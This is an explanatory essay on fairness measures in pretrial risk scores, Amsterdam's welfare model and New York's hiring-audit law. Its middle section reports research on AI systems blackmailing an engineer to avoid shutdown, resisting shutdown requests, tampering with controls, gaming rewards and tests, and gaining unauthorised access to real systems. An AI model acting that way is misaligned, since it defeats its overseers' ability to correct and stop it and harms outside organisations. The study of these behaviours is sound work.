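In all of these studies, people moved part of the way towards the tool. Green and Chen's participants closed about 61 per cent of the gap between their own estimates and the tool's. In Dane County, the score reduced a 30-point disagreement between the judge and the tool by 5.6 points, or about 19 per cent. Kentucky's judges moved 4 points out of a possible 37, or 11 per cent. The comparison is rough because it sets estimates against decisions, but it suggests that Green and Chen's experiment greatly overstated how much a score would influence a court.

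The evidence on race is less consistent. Volunteers raised their estimates slightly more for Black defendants, while the Dane County trial found no change in racial fairness. Both findings could be correct, because a difference of about one percentage point in estimated risk would rarely change a bail decision, and a trial of that size could not detect so small an effect on who goes to jail.

Less rigorous studies report larger benefits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies in which risk tools reduced the odds of imprisonment by 37 per cent, enough to lower a rate of 50 per cent to about 39 per cent. The reviewers judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the same tool as Dane County. Arnold Ventures, which paid for the tool's development, reports that more people went home without money bail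 and that new crime did not increase. The county also changed its policies and trained its judges, and the effects of those changes are hard to separate from the tool's without a randomised control group. They may well have mattered more than the scores. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (2024) notes that in most places the recommendations are only advice, and courts generally cannot make judges follow them.

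Requiring judges to follow risk scores would not always improve decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges used useful information that the tool lacked, and they paid more attention to aggravating circumstances and to charges of violence against adults. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of how a person will behave.

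### What a guarantee about the score is worth

A fairness guarantee for a score carries over to decisions only if people apply the score in the same way to every group. Suppose two groups each include 600 people who would have no new arrest, and a tool flags 180 of them in each group, so both false positive rates are 30 per cent. Judges detain everyone the tool flags, along with 10 per cent of the other 420 people in the first group and 20 per cent in the second. They therefore needlessly detain 222 people in the first group and 264 in the second. The false positive rates of their decisions are 37 and 44 per cent, although the score's rates are still equal.

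The same problem affects Reich and Vijaykumar's method of combining calibrated scores with equal error rates, which works only if the judge applies the intended threshold. Conversely, an unequal score, such as the one ProPublica criticised in Broward County, harms nobody if judges ignore it. The impossibility results are more robust than the guarantees because they apply to judges' decisions as well as to scores.

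A county that wants equal error rates therefore has to measure them in its judges' decisions, and keep measuring them, because a score's influence can fade. Withholding scores at random, as Dane County did, can show whether a score increased unnecessary bail more for one group than for another. But this measures only the change the score caused. The error rates themselves depend on how the people who received cash bail would have behaved without it, so even a well-run trial cannot show that the rates are equal.

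## How trained AI systems compare with the agent models

Researchers can run the same AI agent through the same situation thousands of times to test whether a behaviour predicted by an agent theorem appears. It is harder to find out whether the behaviour appears for the reason given in the theorem, because the agent theorems assume a known goal and researchers cannot simply look up a language model's goals.

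### Too much of a good score

The proxy model predicts that as an agent keeps raising its score on an incomplete goal, its true performance will rise and then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in language models. Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Asking real people at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in their place. They then trained smaller reward models on the gold model's rankings of pairs of answers and used these as the proxies.

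In the simplest method they studied, the language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold model's average score for the chosen answers followed

R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how much the chosen answers differ from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score rises from 0 to a peak of 1.25 at about 1,400 answers per question, then falls to 1.16 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with at most 1,000 answers per question, then confirmed it at 60,000. The true score rose and fell in a similar way under reinforcement learning, which uses the proxy's scores to adjust the language model itself, but the formula was slightly different.

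The fall in the true score means that the proxy's errors were either systematic or much more irregular than ordinary random noise. With ordinary noise, picking the answer with the highest proxy score would partly reward luck, but the true score would keep rising. If noise and real quality varied equally, half of every gain on the proxy would be real. Systematic errors would fit the proxy model, although Gao and colleagues did not identify what their proxies had left out.

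Larger proxies and more data gave better true scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and its true score peaked at almost the same d. This counts against the idea that a more capable system will always exploit a flawed measure sooner, but the comparison covers only two model sizes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. A developer still cannot use these curves to work out how many human comparisons to buy, because Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes. Even so, the rise and fall has the best experimental support of all the agent models' predictions.

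### Agents that exploit their rewards

Over-optimisation makes a chatbot write worse answers and an agent take worse actions. Researchers often study the agent case in gridworlds, small simulated worlds laid out like a chessboard. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the agent receives a visible reward while the researchers keep a hidden score for what they actually want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted these worlds into text and gave them to language models.

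In one world, a boat should complete laps of a track and earns reward on certain tiles along the way. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell into stepping on and off a single tile. The scores suggest that it was not maximising a proxy, though the behaviour resembles that, because the loop was a poor way to earn even the visible reward. GPT-5-mini averaged 9 on the visible reward and 13 on the hidden score, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24 and 48. The prompts also contained no mention of rewards or laps. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

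Their training experiments are better evidence for the proxy model. When they used reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the visible reward rose while the hidden score failed to improve or got worse. In the theorem, harm comes from an agent that searches too well, but they attribute these results to too little searching. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, then stuck to it and never discovered the safer alternative.

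A separate worry is that a model that learns to exploit rewards in one task will start misbehaving in others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines versions of OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flawed rewards in programming tasks. They showed some misaligned behaviour elsewhere, but both scored 0 per cent on the study's main test of misalignment. Two models are too few to show how common such side effects are. The proxy model doesn't cover them, since it describes only what an agent gives up in pursuit of its score.

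### Training on the test

A safety test is also a proxy. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learned from company emails that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

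| Extra training | Misaligned choices in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good choices in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good choices with ethical reasons, about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Good choices with ethical reasons, 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits. Training on the advice, which did not resemble the test, worked as well on the test with a fraction of the text and produced better results on an audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on the similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

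The test had stopped tracking its target, as one would expect from the proxy model. But the audits did not get worse as the test result improved, so this case does not resemble the second half of Gao and colleagues' curve. The harm was that a developer who saw only the fall from 22 to 3 per cent would have thought the model much safer than it was.

Kutasov and colleagues also proposed a cause for the blackmail that does not appear in any of the theorems. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of human writing, including science fiction about dangerous machines. The researchers think that when a situation is too unlike its safety training, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. No theorem about incentives predicts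 this effect, because a name does not change what an agent would lose by shutting down. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that being shut down would stop them from achieving their assigned goal, which is almost exactly Omohundro's argument. But a model could have learned this argument from its training data, so repeating it is not enough to show that the model weighed its options as the theorems assume.

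### Off switches in small worlds

The power-seeking theorems predict that agents with most goals will avoid shutdown. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld in which an agent must pass through a corridor, where it has a 50 per cent chance of being stopped for good. The agent can take a detour to a button that disables the off switch. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. If it is stopped, it keeps losing points until step 100.

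Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 14. The direct route is worth 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100), or −29 points on average, and the detour is worth 36, so any agent that learns to maximise this reward will take the detour and press the button. The gridworld is therefore useful for testing methods meant to prevent such behaviour, but it cannot show how common the incentive is, because the designers built it in.

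A good result in such a world can also mislead. When Çağatan and Zhao tested language models in one, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. After walking into the tile and being stopped, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

### Goals or confusion

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance up to then, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models worked on a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and answered further problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to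 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* asks whether the models wanted to survive or were unsure which instruction mattered more. Its researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version, and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure:

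| Instructions to the model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no warning about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown matters more than the problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini. There were no failures in 1,000 runs, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, so the behaviour may not have vanished. Gemini's written reasoning suggested confusion. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the failures without a warning and in 89 per cent of the rarer failures with one.

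A commenter on the post objects that the models may still have identified shutdown as an obstacle to their task but prioritized a clear instruction. Another replies that protecting one assigned task is different from wanting to survive in general. The first answers that the reasoning is the same, and that a smarter model would apply it to more tasks.

The theorems support the first commenter on one point, since they require only a goal that shutdown would frustrate, regardless of where the goal came from. But the last row of the table is hard to reconcile with any wider goal, because a model with a goal beyond the maths problems would still have had a reason to stay on after solving them, and none of the three models tried to. Thorstad's example of his dog suggests how an agent can have a goal and still be easy to stop. The dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found, but drops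 it when he asks.

It therefore matters a great deal whether a model's goals come from its instructions or its training, because one added sentence can override goals that come from instructions but may not override those that come from training. Google DeepMind's researchers do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere. They see the result as a warning about accidents, because users cannot foresee every way their instructions might conflict.

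### Shutdown during ordinary work

Maths problems with a dramatic interruption are an odd job for an AI agent. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took recordings of agents doing programming work, inserted a request to stop at various points, and asked seven models what they would do next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. In 63,000 trials, these shares did not stop:

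| | Fixing software bugs | Command-line tasks | Real developers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All models, after confirming the signature | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

When the models had no way to check a request to stop, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 per cent of the command-line trials and Qwen in almost half. But these two were also the hardest to fool with a fake request. When the researchers hid one in a file the agent was reading, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Some apparent resistance may therefore be sensible suspicion. Other cases looked more like eagerness to finish. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its budget, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly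 before the budget ran out.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested a wider range of behaviour, including tampering with shutdown controls and taking another team's computing budget. Each of their seven office tasks had an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect, although it should have made an agent that weighed success against the rules more willing to break them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) mentions a similar result in chess, where agents facing a powerful opponent sometimes altered the board, especially when told they could not win by normal play.

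These rates are far below what a count of possible goals would suggest, but they do not refute the theorems, because companies train their models to follow instructions and the models' goals are therefore not a random draw from all possible goals. The tests support the narrower claim that an agent will occasionally break a rule or ignore a request when doing so is the way to finish its task.

AI systems have also protected other AI systems from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers think this may reflect patterns in human writing about protecting others. The theorems concern an agent's own options, so they don't cover an agent that saves another agent for the other agent's sake.

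### Where the test ended

Safety tests usually take place in simulations, on the assumption that the agent's actions cannot affect anyone outside. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which this assumption was false. Claude models were told in a set of cybersecurity exercises that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. While trying to complete the exercises, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

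In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. Its researchers later restarted the models from midway through the recordings and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the same model, shown single pieces of evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and called this biased reasoning.

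Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to go ahead with it.

In the Markov decision processes behind the power-seeking theorems, an agent always knows which state it is in, and its goal cannot distort what it believes. The incidents also do not look like a search for power, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. They are closer to the proxy model, where the exercise corresponds to the score and the interests of outsiders correspond to the feature missing from it. Anthropic is reporting on its own models here, and it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate investigation.

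Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that a model said to have "gone rogue" has crossed a line that people drew, in a situation they did not foresee. This partly fits the incidents, because people left the connection open and none of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack. The argument does not explain why Mythos 5 discounted the evidence it had.

The incidents also make the shutdown results less reassuring. If Gemini resisted because it took the shutdown message for a puzzle, that is reassuring only if it can tell puzzles from real requests, which may be hard. Biyani and colleagues had two AI judges rate how likely transcripts were to come from a test. The ratings averaged 0.79 for the tests they had built from developers' sessions and 0.81 for transcripts of real use.

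### Predictions without a test

Biyani and colleagues measured what agents do after a request to stop arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score perfectly. The maths test gave models a chance to interfere with a shutdown before it happened, but only to protect a task they had just received. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about goals that an agent acquires in training and carries into new situations, and none of these shutdown tests isolates such goals. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) also treats as an open question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

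No one has directly tested the count of goals on language models either. A researcher would have to train many copies of an agent on shuffled versions of the same rewards and record how many avoid shutdown, which is feasible in a gridworld but very expensive for a large model. Biyani and colleagues suggest a cheaper step: running their test on models deliberately trained to have harmful goals. The results would show how such models respond to a request to stop, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

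## Fairness definitions in use in Amsterdam and New York

A city can count how often its software wrongly flags people from different groups, whereas nobody knows how often ordinary training produces a power-seeking agent. Amsterdam did this count for Smart Check, a model that screened applications for welfare benefits, and abandoned the model after seeing the results of a pilot. New York City has required a simpler count for hiring software since July 2023, but leaves the counting to employers and the auditors they hire.

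### How Smart Check chose whom to flag

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall, and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases, and save €2.4 million a year.

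Smart Check's model calculated a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that shows how much each feature adds to a score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the case had proved "investigation-worthy". Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

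According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, when the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged, because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They considered equalising the proportion of flags that were wrong, but thought this measured the efficiency of the predictions more than their effect on vulnerable groups.

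Two groups can have the same false positive share even when people who have done nothing wrong are more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 47 of 100 in another need investigating, and the model wrongly flags 15 in each group. The city's measure, the false positive share, is 15 per cent for both groups because it divides wrong flags by all applicants. The false positive rate divides them by only the applicants who did not need investigating, 40 in the first group and 53 in the second, which gives 38 and 28 per cent.

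### What the first model's figures imply

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three rows are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch applicants, a split like the one over COMPAS.

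Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group with nothing to investigate. That is 17.68/43.88, or 40 per cent, for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70/25.86, or 53 per cent, for Dutch applicants, so the base rates are about 60 and 47 per cent respectively. Subtracting wrong flags from all flags leaves the correct ones, which cover 59 per cent of the non-Dutch applications that needed investigating and 44 per cent of the Dutch ones.

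Chouldechova's equation, which links the false positive rate to the base rate and the other two measures, should then return the published false positive rates:

Non-Dutch: 0.597/0.403 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.592 = 0.44

Dutch: 0.470/0.530 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.444 = 0.26

It does, but this shows only that the published percentages are consistent with one another, since the base rates come from the same figures.

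These base rates are far too high to describe ordinary applicants. Caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the welfare population, but more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy. The table therefore probably describes a sample with far more suspicious cases than the welfare population, and the difference between 60 and 47 per cent may be due more to whom caseworkers chose to investigate than to how applicants behaved.

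### The reweighting and the pilot

Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' flags, which few governments do before introducing a model. It found the opposite bias, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

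To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data so that some cases counted more than others. Suppose the data include 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with a Western nationality, 45 of them investigation-worthy. In the non-Western group, the designers could give each of the 60 a weight of 0.875 and each of the other 40 a weight of 1.19. In the Western group, they could give each of the 45 a weight of 1.17 and each of the other 55 a weight of 0.86. About 52.5 per cent of the weighted cases in each group would then be investigation-worthy, and the model would be less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk.

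After the reweighting, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

In the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the number increased, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

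The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account than Lighthouse Reports. According to the site's summary of the final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because Lighthouse has published its data. But it notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two methods on the same applications.

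The city had good reason to call the bias analysis inconclusive. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the shares were 20 and 24.4 per cent, it would arise about one time in thirty. The same 22 per cent relative difference can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought another 12 months of testing might have settled the matter.

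### Why the bias may have reversed

The training data covered only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on slight suspicion but non-Dutch applicants only on strong suspicion, they would find problems more often among the non-Dutch applicants they investigated, even if the two groups were equally honest. A model trained on the results would then treat non-Dutch applicants as riskier. This would explain how caseworkers with a bias against Dutch applicants could produce a model with the opposite bias. It is only a hypothesis, but it fits the base rates and the city's findings about its caseworkers.

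The labels may also be biased. The city admitted that staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" differently. If they judged the same untidy paperwork more harshly when a non-Dutch person submitted it, the model would have learned their prejudice. It would also have been wrong about non-Dutch applicants even more often than the table shows, because the table relies on similar judgements to decide which flags were correct.

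Both explanations concern the first model. The reweighted model looked balanced on earlier data but not in the pilot, so the reversal must come from chance or from a difference between the earlier data and the pilot. The pilot had different applicants, who applied in a different year. The staff who judged its flags were handling live cases, whereas the earlier experts knew their conclusions would affect nobody. Reweighting balances the data a model learns from, but it cannot guarantee a balanced result for new applicants.

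The threshold best explains the increase in investigations. If half of the training cases warranted investigation, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 would mean a 56 per cent chance that a similar case did too. But if new applicants resembled the training cases except that only 7 per cent warranted investigation, the same score would mean a chance of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with at least a 56 per cent chance, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

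A low threshold is a weaker explanation for the reversal, because it leads to more wrong flags in every group. It could still have contributed if more women than men had scores just above 0.56. To tell these explanations apart, the city would have had to investigate a random sample of applications, including ones that neither the model nor a caseworker had flagged.

### Whether narrowing one gap must widen another

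The theorem rules out making certain fairness measures equal at the same time, but a model that is unequal on all of them may still have room to improve on all of them. The theorem therefore does not imply Lighthouse Reports' claim that, when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates is mathematically certain to widen the gap in the share of flags that are wrong, in the share of people flagged, or in both.

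The first version of Smart Check had such room. Suppose the city had cancelled one in six of its flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. Suppose it had also found better information about Dutch applicants, which let it replace 10 wrong flags per 1,000 applicants with 10 correct ones. Every gap would have narrowed:

| | Non-Dutch, before | Dutch, before | Non-Dutch, after | Dutch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
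| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | 44.2% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 12.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| False negative rate | 40.8% | 55.6% | 50.6% | 53.5% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% | 33.3% | 36.7% |

This might not be a good policy. The city would miss more of the non-Dutch applications that needed investigating, and it would have to use nationality to decide whose flags to cancel, which may be illegal. But the example shows that the trade-off is not mathematically inevitable.

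The measure Amsterdam chose conflicts with the others even less. If the model flagged 40 per cent of each group, 25 per cent correctly and 15 per cent wrongly, the groups would match on the share flagged, the false positive share and the share of flags that were wrong, even if their base rates were 60 and 47 per cent. Only the false positive and false negative rates would differ.

In practice, the gap in the share of wrong flags grew substantially after the reweighting, but this is a finding about this model and this way of correcting it. Elzayn and Goldin's equation comes closer to supporting the whack-a-mole claim because it holds the total of two kinds of unfairness fixed for scores of a given accuracy, though better information can still reduce that total.

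Lighthouse Reports also found that the reweighting widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and it calls such trade-offs between groups unavoidable. The impossibility theorem does not show that they are unavoidable either, because it concerns definitions of fairness, not ways of dividing people into groups. The city could not have noticed the change, because it did not include whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

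### The return to caseworkers

When the city stopped the pilot, caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says this too was a decision to use a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

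Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to the whole project. He warned that a model balanced by nationality could still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Berkers replies that many of his concerns about hidden, overlapping biases apply equally to caseworkers, but this does not answer the objection about judging citizens from data.

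The people Smart Check would have screened had a formal say through the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the designers to remove age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Council member Anke van der Vliet agrees that the existing system also discriminates, and says the council had always said so.

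Their distrust may be common among benefit recipients. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow decision by a person and a faster one by an AI that wrongly rejected more applicants. Recipients were more reluctant than non-recipients to accept the AI. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when they were paid for accurate guesses.

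Berkers and Chen are right that bias alone was no reason to prefer the caseworkers to Smart Check. A stronger reason to stop using Smart Check was that, according to Lighthouse Reports' figures, it led to more investigations without making each one much more likely to find a problem. It would have been much harder to justify abandoning a model that halved the number of needless investigations, even if its errors were slightly uneven across groups.

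The caseworkers' bias still needs attention, but Amsterdam has postponed its promised report on it several times. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city cannot prevent bias because every human being has it. He explained that a second person checks each decision on an application, and that the city planned a pilot to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks are a good test because they show how often each group's cases have problems, regardless of whom caseworkers suspect.

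Evidence from other cities suggests that applicants' treatment can depend on who handles their case. In 2025, the Nederlandse Arbeidsinspectie, the Dutch labour inspectorate, interviewed 18 caseworkers in nine municipalities and discussed fictional cases with them. The caseworkers differed, even within the same municipality, in how far they adapted benefits to an applicant's circumstances, and the inspectorate warned that this could lead to unequal treatment. The study was about this flexibility, not suspicion of fraud, so it is only indirect evidence about the flags in Amsterdam.

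### New York's impact ratio

Amsterdam chose a definition of fairness for its own model, while New York City chose one for private employers in Local Law 144, which the council passed in 2021. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must get an independent audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. This is below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold that American regulators use. The law sets no minimum, so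 an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, and still comply.

The impact ratio is a form of statistical parity because it compares only how often the tool selects people from each group. It does not require knowing who would have done the job well, so it is easy to calculate and avoids the conflict between definitions. However, it cannot show whether a tool rejects good candidates from one group more often than from another.

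For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the score range. Suppose two groups have 100 candidates each. Half of each group score 40, and the other half score 90 in the first group and 60 in the second. The median is 50, so half of each group score above it and the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But an employer who interviews only people who score above 80 will interview 50 candidates from the first group and none from the second.

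Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law also leaves open whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, its impact ratio is 0.9. If recruiters then interview 40 per cent of those men and 30 per cent of those women, 20 per cent of all the men and 13.5 per cent of all the women get interviews, and the ratio for the whole process is about 0.68. The same problem arose with judges, whose decisions can be unequal even when the score has equal error rates.

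### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had posted one, although an industry report estimated that more than 98 per cent of them use software to track applicants.

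The small number of published audits does not prove that many employers broke New York's law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight may not have to publish anything. Wright and others, who found only 13 different audit reports in an earlier study, called this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

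In 53 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and others had found that 96 per cent of individual ratios were above 0.8. These findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If every ratio had an independent 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about half of audits with 18 ratios would include at least one that low. Some low ratios may therefore be due to chance, especially in small groups.

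Missing data make the results harder to interpret. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.8, and the sex of another 25 applicants is unknown. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, its selection rate for women would be 40/125 and the ratio 0.64. If all 25 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that gave enough information, and 70 per cent of the ranges extended below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

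Some audits provide almost no information about how a tool treats people. The law lets an auditor use test data if there are too few real applicants, and auditors did so in 16 per cent of the reports. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to give every group a ratio close to 1, however biased the real tool is. An auditor may also combine data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If one company set a much higher passing score than the others, the combined figures would not show the effect.

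### Enforcement since 2025

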